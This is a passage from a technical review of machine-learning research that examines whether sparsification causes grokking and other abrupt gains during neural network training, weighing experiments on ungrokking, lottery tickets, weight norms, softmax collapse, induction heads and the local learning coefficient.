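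Varma and colleagues set the slow learning by hand, using a smaller starting weight. They leave open, among other questions, why generalising circuits develop more slowly in real networks. They say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it. They suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

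### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store another answer for each pair added to the training set, so it should need a larger weight norm as the dataset grows. The generalising circuit can add new pairs without changing, so its norm should stay constant. Varma and colleagues infer that the two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size, below which weight decay should favour memorisation.

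The premise was tested on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same output when they had more examples. For networks that had learned to add, the required norm did not depend on the number of examples. But it varied widely between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

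The theory also predicts that a network will stop generalising if its training set shrinks enough, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on only a small subset. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. This differs from the usual kind of forgetting, in which new material overwrites old, because the networks saw no new examples. Test accuracy dropped over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the strength of weight decay hardly affected where that range lay, as the theory predicts. Most of the nine other tasks showed the same pattern.

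This is the strongest evidence for circuit efficiency, because the experimenters reversed the outcome by changing only the amount of data. It is evidence that training leads to whichever solution is more efficient, but not much evidence about how many units or frequencies each solution uses.

Close to the critical size, a network might end with a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy, which the paper calls semi-grokking. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way, one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

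Six runs out of 200 is weak support, and the researchers expect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training. A stable mixture is also hard to reconcile with the simplified model, in which one circuit takes over completely when κ is above 2. The transformer's κ should be above 2 because it multiplies more than two layers of weights.

The critical size also depends on a network's earlier training. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs could end at about 70% test accuracy, but networks that had first learned from all pairs reached that level when then trained on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists two studies from 2024 that also explain grokking by a critical amount of data.

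Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that transformers trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 53 generalised with a weight decay of 5 but never with 1. The networks with weaker decay may only have needed longer training. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of decay affects only how long generalisation takes, and the dataset was evidently large enough, since the networks with stronger decay generalised.

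### Formation and removal

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the gradual growth of a generalising circuit followed by the removal of the memorising parts. This combines two claims, that the circuit forms before test accuracy rises and that accuracy rises because removing the memorising parts lets the circuit determine the answers. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, since the circuit might grow until it outweighs the memorised answers, whether or not these disappear.

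The excluded loss is good evidence that the circuit forms early. The transformer already depended on the five key frequencies to answer the training pairs thousands of epochs before the test loss dropped.

Timing alone does not show how much removal contributes to generalisation, because the circuit was still improving while the other frequencies disappeared. The restricted loss continued to fall during cleanup, and in the two-layer network the leading frequencies grew as the others faded. A more direct test is to delete the other frequencies by hand before training removes them. When Nanda and colleagues did this, accuracy rose earlier than in the intact network. They conclude that the network could already generalise, apart from the noise it had yet to remove.

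High accuracy on that test could come partly from memorised answers. The deletion keeps only waves in a + b, and the researchers compute these waves from the outputs for all pairs, including the training pairs. If all 56 frequencies were kept, this would replace each output with the average over the 113 pairs with the same sum, of which about 34 are training pairs. Even a lookup table that outputs zero for every pair it hasn't stored would then answer almost every pair correctly, because its stored answers would spread to the other pairs with the same sum. Keeping only five frequencies makes the resulting scores much smaller but does not remove the effect. Varma and colleagues warn of the same problem in a similar measure of their own, which tends to overestimate the generalising circuit.

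One run by Varma and colleagues suggests that removing the memorising circuit matters most near the end. They tracked how much each circuit added to the right answer's output. The generalising circuit overtook the memorising one by step 1,500, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. After step 4,000, the generalising circuit's contribution shrank while the test loss kept falling, so growth of that circuit cannot explain this last improvement. By then the memorising circuit added almost nothing to the right answers, but it could still have been raising the scores of wrong answers on the test pairs. They attribute the late fall in test loss to the disappearance of these wrong outputs.

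## Tests of whether sparsity causes generalisation

Sparsity is a sufficient cause of generalisation if making a network sparse is enough to make it generalise. It is necessary if no network generalises without becoming sparse. It sets the timing of generalisation if making a network sparse earlier or later also makes its test accuracy jump earlier or later. Each of these claims can be true or false independently. Activation sparsity, for instance, is not sufficient, because transformers trained on random labels became sparse even though there was no general pattern to learn.

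### Lottery tickets

A lottery ticket is a subnetwork found by pruning a trained network and then reset to its initial weights. The name comes from Frankle and Carbin (2019), who proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can be trained on their own to good performance. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the full network from its random starting weights.
2. Rank the trained weights by size and delete the smallest ones, for instance 60% of them. The record of which weights survive is the mask.
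3. Return the surviving weights to their starting values and train again, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

The surviving weights start from the same values in both runs, so the mask is the only difference.

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023, revised 2025), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo applied this procedure to networks that grok. Their main example is a network with 48 ReLU units that learns addition modulo 67 from 40% of 2,211 pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They use the term "grokked ticket" for a ticket taken after the network has generalised. They measure sparsity as the share of individual weights set to zero, so a network can lose 60% of its weights and still use all 48 units.

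With a grokked ticket, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy. The researchers measured the delay between the two as the time to 95% test accuracy divided by the time to 95% training accuracy. This ratio was lowest when they removed 70% of the weights. With 90% removed, the network no longer generalised. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in a transformer and on other arithmetic operations, sparse parity, polynomial regression and MNIST.

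Tickets taken before epoch 25,000 never generalised fully. They reached about the same test accuracy as the original network had when it was pruned. Early and late tickets had the same share of zero weights, so that share cannot explain why only the late ones generalised fully.

### Matching the norm and the sparsity

Deleting weights also lowers the norm, which might itself speed up generalisation. Keeping 40% of the weights reduces the L2 norm to about 63% (√0.4) of its original value if the mask selects weights regardless of their starting size. Minegishi and colleagues therefore scaled down the starting weights of full networks to match the ticket's L2 norm in one control and its sum of absolute weights in another. Both controls generalised much later than the ticket.

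This rules out the starting norm as the reason for the speed-up, but does little to rule out the norm later in training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that rescaling all weights once, after memorisation, changed the time to grokking by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the usual norm. Starting from a low norm had little effect for the same reason. Holding the norm fixed throughout training had a large effect, but Minegishi and colleagues did not test that.

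To test the effect of sparsity, they pruned untrained networks to the same sparsity as the ticket. They removed weights either at random or with one of three established scoring methods (GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow). All the pruned networks did worse than the full network, and some of the scoring methods did worse than random removal.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the cause is "good structure", not the norm or sparsity. Their controls show that sparsity alone is not sufficient. They do not show that it is unnecessary, because the ticket that generalised quickly was also sparse. Testing whether sparsity is necessary would require a dense network with an equally good structure.

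The ticket also carries information from a network that had already solved the task. The part of the network that encodes the input numbers has 67 × 500 = 33,500 weights. A mask that keeps 40% of these can hold about 32,500 bits, while a list of all 2,211 answers takes about 13,400 bits. The original network was not trained on the test answers, so they cannot have been copied into the mask, but the mask can record much of the rule that this network took thousands of epochs to learn. The quick second run therefore does not show that a network would generalise sooner if it merely became sparse sooner.

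The masks contain traces of the rule. By epoch 2,000, the incoming weights of units in the ticket network formed periodic waves. The full network's weights still looked random at that point but were periodic by epoch 30,000. Masks made before training showed no periodic pattern. "Good structure" on this task therefore includes sparsity in frequency, and the controls are evidence against sparsity as the cause of generalisation only when sparsity means the share of weights that are zero.

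Minegishi and colleagues also compared masks computed 2,000 epochs apart. The masks changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy rose fastest. Each mask keeps the same share of weights, so the comparison can show changes in which weights are largest, but not whether fewer weights matter. The researchers infer that structural change drives generalisation, but the timing would be the same if something else caused both.

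Their best evidence that removing weights can replace weight decay is a grokked ticket with 81% of its weights deleted, which generalised fully without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay helps a network find a good structure and becomes redundant once the network has it.

### Pruning a network that has memorised

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether deleting weights can make a memorising network generalise without changing the remaining weights. They used edge-popup, an algorithm that scores every weight and runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones. It uses the gradient of the training loss to update the scores but not the weights. The table compares edge-popup's test accuracy with that of ordinary training with weight decay from the same starting point.

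| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.53 ± 0.31 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge-popup, weights fixed | 0.68 ± 0.19 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| Edge-popup and weight decay | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Pruning alone raised test accuracy to 0.92, so deleting the right weights can turn a memorising network into one that mostly generalises. Weight decay alone did better, reaching 1.00 by epoch 1,400. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy at epoch 600, although the results with weight decay alone varied widely at that point.

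Choosing a mask by gradient descent is itself a kind of training, with a vast number of subnetworks to choose from. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) used their edge-popup method to find subnetworks that performed well even in networks with random weights. Finding a mask that makes a memorising network generalise therefore doesn't establish that the network already contained a generalising circuit hidden by other weights. Running edge-popup on an untrained network of the same size would help to distinguish a circuit that was already there from one created by the mask search.

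### Penalties that favour sparse solutions

A penalty on the weights can push a network towards sparsity without a mask from an earlier run. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) used such a penalty in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* to show that grokking does not depend on weight decay in particular.

A linear model with two coefficients illustrates their argument. As in the earlier example of diagonal networks, the only training input is (1, 2) and its correct answer is 2, but each coefficient is now a single weight. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Gradient descent on the squared error halves the error at every step, so after ten steps the weights are very close to (0.4, 0.8), the solution that fits the example with the smallest sum of squared weights.

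Adding an L1 penalty of strength λ = 0.001 makes almost no difference during the first ten steps. Afterwards, the penalty slowly moves the coefficients along the line of perfect fits towards (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. The first coefficient falls by 0.4·ηλ per step, so it reaches zero after 1/(ηλ) = 10,000 steps. If the true rule is to output the second input, the model fits its training data after ten steps but learns the rule only after 10,000. Weight decay would leave the model close to (0.4, 0.8) indefinitely, because that solution already has the smallest sum of squares.

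Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues prove a general result for small penalties, under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights. Training first finds weights close to the starting ones that fit the data. It then needs a number of further steps proportional to 1/(ηλ) to bring the penalty close to the lowest value that still allows a perfect fit. The network generalises at this stage only if solutions with a low penalty also work on new examples.

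In experiments on linear problems with a sparse target, an L1 penalty led to grokking. Weight decay alone produced an abrupt change in test error but not generalisation, whatever the scale of the starting weights. For targets that are low-rank matrices, which use only a few directions, the penalty that worked was the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (its strength in each direction). In deeper linear networks, gradient descent found sparse or low-rank solutions without any explicit penalty. Changing the depth alone could make a network grok or stop it from grokking.

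A ReLU network trained on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97 grokked with an L1 penalty, a nuclear-norm penalty or weight decay. In each case, a weaker penalty delayed generalisation for longer. With the L1 penalty, the total weight norm rose even as the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues had tried L1 penalties without success. Since an L1 penalty can work, theirs were probably too strong, although the two studies used different networks and moduli.

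These experiments show that favouring sparse weights can produce generalisation if a sparse solution fits the task, but not that sparse weights are necessary, since two other penalties had the same effect on modular addition. The modular addition experiments measured norms rather than the number of weights or units in use, so it's unclear how sparse those networks became.

### Moving the jump in test accuracy

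In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (earlier titled *Canalization Before Generalization*), Lin and Wang (2026) measured how far brief changes in weight decay moved the jump in test accuracy. They saved the complete state of a training run at many points after memorisation. From each point, they restarted training with stronger or weaker weight decay for 500 epochs, then returned to the original strength. They used ten sizes of change on 70 runs and trained 239,260 variants.

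In the main task, a network must determine whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. One run fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had unpredictable effects on when test accuracy jumped. From about epoch 5,500, stronger decay consistently made the jump happen earlier and weaker decay made it happen later, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still near 50% when this pattern appeared. The pattern also appeared before generalisation on sparse parity and modular addition.

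Early changes to weight decay also led to different solutions. To compare two networks, Lin and Wang took each one's weights when it reached a set test accuracy, the same for both, and measured the test loss along a straight line between them. A hump in the loss indicates that the two solutions lie in separate low-loss regions. On the main task, early changes produced a large hump and late ones almost none. Late in the plateau, weight decay therefore mainly affected when the network generalised and had much less effect on which solution it reached. On modular addition, the hump was already low well before the ordered pattern appeared.

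These interventions show that regularisation can set the timing of generalisation, but not that it does so through sparsification, which Lin and Wang did not measure. In the main task, the total weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for the whole plateau, but the total can stay constant while the weights of some units grow and those of others shrink. Counting the active units in the same runs would help to determine whether sparsification was involved.

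Brief changes to an L1 penalty had a similar effect in the modular addition set-up of Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues. A stronger penalty made the network generalise earlier, and this effect appeared before test accuracy rose. But larger changes had larger effects only shortly before test accuracy jumped.

Lin and Wang selected runs with a long plateau and a single sharp jump, which limits how far the results apply. On the main task, only 105 of 1,000 runs met their criteria, and they used the first 30. On sparse parity, 24 of 508 qualified. They did not screen the 16 runs on modular addition.

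*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) tested more directly how imposed sparsity affects when a network generalises. It replaced the usual layer of a small transformer with a mixture of experts, which sends each input to only some of its groups of units. On modular addition, this network reached 99% test accuracy after about 8,700 epochs, compared with about 24,000 for the ordinary one. Within 40,000 epochs, all 20 sparse networks grokked, but only 12 of the 20 ordinary ones did. A version with a single group, which received every input, was no faster than the ordinary network.

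However, dropout produced a comparable speed-up, even though it only switches units off temporarily and at random. The paper therefore treats the result as a side effect on optimisation. Dropout is also some of the best evidence that sparsification is unnecessary. In the Ising experiments, networks trained with dropout generalised without losing significant units. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, they generalised with much less frequency sparsity than networks trained with weight decay.

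Spectral entropy, another measure of concentration, is high when a signal spreads evenly over many directions and low when a few dominate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that intervening on spectral entropy while holding the weight norm constant delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. The evidence is weak (ten runs, p = 0.044), and all ten networks still grokked. Runs in a norm-controlled comparison also generalised later than unmodified ones, so entropy may not explain the whole delay.

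### The weight norm

According to *Omnigrok*, networks generalise best when their total weight norm lies in an intermediate "Goldilocks" zone. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data outside this zone, and weight decay then takes a long time to bring the norm down into it. This explanation does not require any units to disappear, because the weights of all units can shrink together.

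*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tested this by holding the weight norm fixed after memorisation. The researchers trained two-layer networks with 256 units on addition modulo 59. An unconstrained network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. In the other runs, they rescaled all weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen percentage of that value. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking for two learning rates.

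| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 | 587 |
| 100% | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 115% | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 130% | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks could grok at every norm tested, so grokking doesn't require a particular norm. But the norm strongly affected how long grokking took. At the lower learning rate, each increase of 10 percentage points in the norm roughly doubled the time to grokking, up to a norm of about 125%.

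A large norm appears to delay grokking for reasons beyond the fact that a step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one. If that were the only reason, a higher learning rate should compensate. Going from a norm of 85% at the lower learning rate to 130% at the higher one makes the steps about five times larger relative to the norm, but grokking took eleven times as long.

Holding the norm fixed does not prevent sparsification. Rescaling multiplies every weight by the same factor, so if the useful units grow, all the others must shrink. In the unconstrained runs, frequency sparsity rose as the norm fell, but the researchers did not intervene on sparsity. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a lower norm speeds up generalisation directly or by letting the network concentrate on a few frequencies sooner.

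The norm also matters less in some settings. With layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, fixing the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak effect. On sparse parity, the delay at high norms only partly appeared.

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, found that a network can grok while its weight norm rises. The network had three layers of width 200 and learned MNIST from 1,000 images, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Under ordinary weight decay, its norm fell as it grokked. Golechha then subtracted a tiny multiple of the squared norm from the loss, which rewarded larger weights, and the network still grokked even though its norm rose throughout.

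This is good evidence that a falling norm is not necessary. It doesn't show that weight decay is unnecessary, because Golechha trained with it. The paper also contradicts itself on the loss function, giving cross-entropy in the text but squared error in the table of settings.

Golechha measured activation sparsity as the share of outputs below a threshold, and found that it levelled off just before test accuracy jumped. By this measure, the jump happened without further sparsification, although an earlier change might have contributed to it. The number of active units could still have fallen during the jump.

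In a similar MNIST network, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that activation sparsity tracked the approach to grokking and grokking itself, but did not signal a later collapse in test performance.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Lyu and colleagues (2024) developed another account, in which the delay comes from a late move from the lazy to the rich regime. A network with large starting weights first fits its training data in the lazy regime, and generalises only once it begins to learn new features.

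The best evidence on whether sparsity causes generalisation is grokking without regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kumar and colleagues showed grokking can occur without weight decay in shallow networks trained on squared error. Lyu and colleagues proved that larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both lengthen the delay before generalisation, which is proportional to 1/λ under gradient flow, where λ is the strength of weight decay.

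*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes the lazy-regime account as the prominent explanation of grokking and argues that its training method, GrokAlign, should therefore shorten the delay before generalisation. GrokAlign sped up grokking more than two competing methods did on an XOR task, MNIST, modular addition and sparse parity. This is only indirect evidence for the lazy-regime account, because GrokAlign may work for other reasons.

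Whether generalisation requires sparsification under this account depends on the network and on how sparsity is measured. In diagonal linear networks, moving into the rich regime means relying on fewer nonzero coefficients. In Gromov's shallow network, which grokked modular addition without regularisation, the generalising solution has periodic weights, so it is sparse in frequency. Neither case implies that a ReLU network must lose units, since units can learn new features without any of them shrinking. The account predicts that weights move far from their starting values, which can happen whether the number of active units rises, falls or stays constant.

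### The numerical limits of the softmax

Prieto and colleagues explain why many networks fail to grok without weight decay. Their account concerns the softmax, which turns a network's outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities. The probability of answer y is

e^(z_y) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Once a network answers every training example correctly, training keeps lowering this loss by enlarging the weights along their current direction. This changes none of the network's answers, so it does nothing for generalisation.

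Computers store numbers with limited precision, so training eventually stops as the outputs grow. Suppose the correct answer has an output of 17 and the only other answer has an output of 0. Softmax takes the exponential of each output, and dividing both exponentials by e¹⁷ leaves 1 and e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding e⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct answer is then 1, and both the loss and the gradient for that answer are 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

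Researchers tested whether Softmax Collapse, a failure caused by rounding errors, can prevent grokking. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With a suitable amount of training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when Softmax Collapse began. In 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further. When the researchers set the gradient for the correct answer to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way. These interventions are strong evidence that rounding errors can prevent grokking.

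Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, equal to z + 1 for positive z and 1/(1 − z) for negative z. This version, StableMax, let networks grok modular arithmetic and sparse parity without regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially. They argue that failures to grok without regularisation, such as those Nanda and colleagues reported, result from rounding errors and do not show that a network needs weight decay to find a general solution.

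The delay also depends on how easily a network can memorise. The usual set-up gives each number its own input, which makes memorisation easy. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy rose together. Their account leaves some cases unexplained. Networks with more than one hidden layer trained with squared error still failed to generalise without regularisation, even though enlarging the outputs eventually raises that loss.

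To remove the delay itself, they developed ⊥Grad, an optimiser that discards the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. With plain gradient descent, the remaining step is at right angles to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem it cannot shorten that vector. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Even fast generalisation therefore does not require the total weight norm to fall.

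The StableMax and ⊥Grad results cover accuracy and norms, so they do not establish whether the networks became sparse. Some units can shrink under ⊥Grad as long as others grow by at least as much in squared norm. With StableMax, the active-unit count could fall because a few units grow much faster than the rest. Measuring that count and the IPR in these runs would show whether networks can generalise without weight decay and without becoming sparse by either measure.

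## Other abrupt changes during training

In most of the other sudden improvements that researchers have studied, the network starts using more of its capacity. Units may shrink during the plateau before the loss drops, but the drop itself usually comes from units growing. Pruning experiments do produce abrupt changes through sparsity, but there the experimenter removes the weights.

### Staircase loss curves

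Kunin and colleagues predict that networks with small starting weights have staircase loss curves. Each drop begins when a dormant unit becomes active, so the number of active units grows. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) shows why this growth is necessary. On a flat stretch, the loss can fall only through changes to certain small units, which the paper calls "escape neurons". Adjusting the active units or removing idle ones does not lower it.

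Some units can shrink and others grow in the same run. *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2020) follows 100 units trained on a target that depends on only two of 100 inputs. After an initial phase, most units slowly died out. The loss then stayed almost constant until a few of the inactive units grew, when it fell quickly. The next drop came when one more unit grew. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so these drops were gains in generalisation. They coincided with the growth of units, whereas other units continued to die out while the loss was flat.

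Deeper networks seem to behave similarly. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), training first leaves the starting point in a sparse direction. If the resulting network is too sparse to fit the data, the loss levels off again, and training then escapes in a less sparse direction. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that no proof yet covers the whole of training in deeper networks.

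### Identical units that specialise

Since the 1990s, physicists have studied another kind of plateau, using student networks that learn to imitate teacher networks. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) solved the equations for two-layer networks that learn from a continuing stream of examples. Much of this work concerns soft committee machines, which are networks that simply add up the outputs of their hidden units. During the plateau, all the student's units do roughly the same thing. They then specialise, each imitating a particular teacher unit, and the error falls again.

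Suppose the teacher computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the student has two units. While these units are identical, the best incoming weights for both are about (0.53, 0.53), which give a mean squared error of 0.18. For the input (1, −1), the teacher outputs 1 but the student outputs 0. The error can reach zero only if the units become different, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). This change increases the length of each unit's incoming weight vector from 0.75 to 1.

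The student can improve without losing units, even if it has more than the teacher. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student with four units learned from a teacher with two. After specialisation, two student units imitated the first teacher unit and the other two imitated the second. The length of the plateau was proportional to the number of student units, so spare units delayed the improvement. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports much shorter plateaus with an optimised learning rule than with standard backpropagation.

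Specialisation can be a phase transition in the strict sense, although with the amount of data, not training time, as the variable. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses networks with N inputs and a very large number K of hidden units, trained on P examples with noise set by a temperature 1/β. A specialised solution exists only if

β·P/(N·K) > 60.99

With N = 1,000, K = 100 and β = 1, this requires about 6.1 million examples. The degree of specialisation is the difference between a unit's match with its own teacher unit and its match with the others. By the paper's formula, it is about 0.6 out of 1 at the threshold, so specialisation appears abruptly. The unspecialised solution remains a local minimum with any number of examples, so training can still get stuck in it.

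### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, for example, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It usually needs a second head in an earlier layer, which copies information from each token to the one after it.

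*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed over the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

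To test the connection between induction heads and in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could combine information about a token and its predecessor within one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. This is strong causal evidence for small models. The researchers did not run removal experiments on the largest models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of training for some of them. They acknowledge that another change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

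Here the part of the network in use grows, because it gains a circuit that the new ability depends on. An older route can fall out of use at the same time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer on a task in which the answer appears earlier in the input. Early in training, heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answer. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The experiment left their connection to the second layer intact, so it does not show that the heads themselves had become unnecessary.

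### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how many directions in the weights matter to the loss near a solution. It is a broader measure than a count of units, since directions can become irrelevant even if every unit stays active. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks to zero, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

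V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the volume is the area of a disc of radius √ε, or πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is unused. The volume is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each independent weight with a quadratic effect adds ½ to λ, one whose effect grows with the fourth power adds ¼, and an unused weight adds nothing.

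The coefficient therefore rises when more directions start to affect the loss and falls when some of them stop. Each ReLU unit in the parity network of Merrill and colleagues has 42 parameters, but one direction never affects the loss, because scaling the unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. A unit can therefore add at most 41/2 = 20.5 to λ, and a dead unit adds nothing.

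In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights, received pairs of inputs and answers from a random linear rule, and predicted the next answer. To estimate λ, they moved the weights randomly around their current values and measured how much the loss rose. They divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off.

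| Model and stage | Steps | Main change | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | rises |
| Language, 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases | rises |
| Language, 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form | falls |
| Language, 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning appear | rises |
| Regression, 1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts without using the examples | rises |
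| Regression, 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | rises |
| Regression, 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | Specialises in typical inputs | falls |

In-context learning emerged while λ was rising in both models. In the language model, λ had fallen just before this, and the researchers do not know why.

The fall in λ in the regression model is more clearly connected to sparsification. Many of the scaling weights in the model's final normalisation layer went to zero, so its output depended on only a few internal dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. As the model became sparser, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so it generalised less well beyond its training distribution.

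Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that defines λ, explains rises more easily than falls. With n training examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·ln(n)

where L is the loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. The first is better up to about 7,100 examples and the second beyond that, so more data favours the more complex solution. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the sum, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation of the falling stages is still missing. They also do not claim that changes in λ cause changes in ability.

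### A claimed collapse at grokking

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* that grokking results from a collapse in complexity, during which λ falls from about p²/2 to p/2. For arithmetic modulo p = 97, λ would fall from 4,704.5 to 48.5. These numbers come from a stylised model, and the paper's measurements on a real transformer use other quantities.

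The transformer had 48 layers and learned arithmetic modulo 97. To find out which attention heads affected its answers, the researchers replaced a head's output on one calculation with its output on another. At step 1,000, when the network had memorised its training data, influential heads were scattered across all layers. By step 100,000, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and skipping the heads in the middle 16 had almost no effect on accuracy. Fewer heads affected the answer, which is a form of sparsification. The researchers compared only four points in training, too few to show whether the heads lost their influence before or after test accuracy rose.

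Frequency sparsity in the weights that encode the input numbers also rose sharply as the network generalised, while a measure of the weights' complexity fell. To calculate this measure, the researchers sorted each layer's weights by value into four equal groups and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce the resulting pattern. Because each group always contains a quarter of the weights, the measure responds to regular patterns but not to a growing share of weights near zero.

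The stylised model has one weight for each pair of frequencies, p² in total, and addition needs only the p pairs in which both frequencies match. At every step, the model deletes all weights below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use half the number of remaining weights as a proxy for λ. This proxy falls because the model is built to delete weights. They state that this is neither a calculation of λ for the transformer nor a proof about gradient descent.

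Their explanation of the timing also has a problem. They assign these costs to the two solutions:

memorising: β·p²·ln(n)

generalising: n·ε + β·p·ln(n)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, n grows with training, and ε is the generalising solution's remaining error. They argue that training favours the generalising solution once n is large. But n grows much faster than ln(n), so for a fixed ε the formulas favour memorisation at large n. With β = ε = 1 and p = 97, they switch to favouring memorisation at about n = 108,000. The argument requires ε to vanish during training, which does not follow from the formulas.

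### Gains in ability during pretraining

Studies of pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, provide little evidence that a loss of units produces new abilities. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a simplified transformer and task, the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. Because the restriction holds from the start of training, it is not a fall in the share of the network in use. They also found that the time to emergence grew with the square of the input length.

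In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the concentration that accompanied the rise in accuracy did not last, and Luo and colleagues' SiLU models became denser with more training data. Hoogland and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which two measures of complexity spiked as a language model's attention began to follow the grammar of sentences. None of these results shows that a language model gained an ability by losing units. To test this, researchers would need to count active units at closely spaced points around such a gain.

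### Sparse double descent

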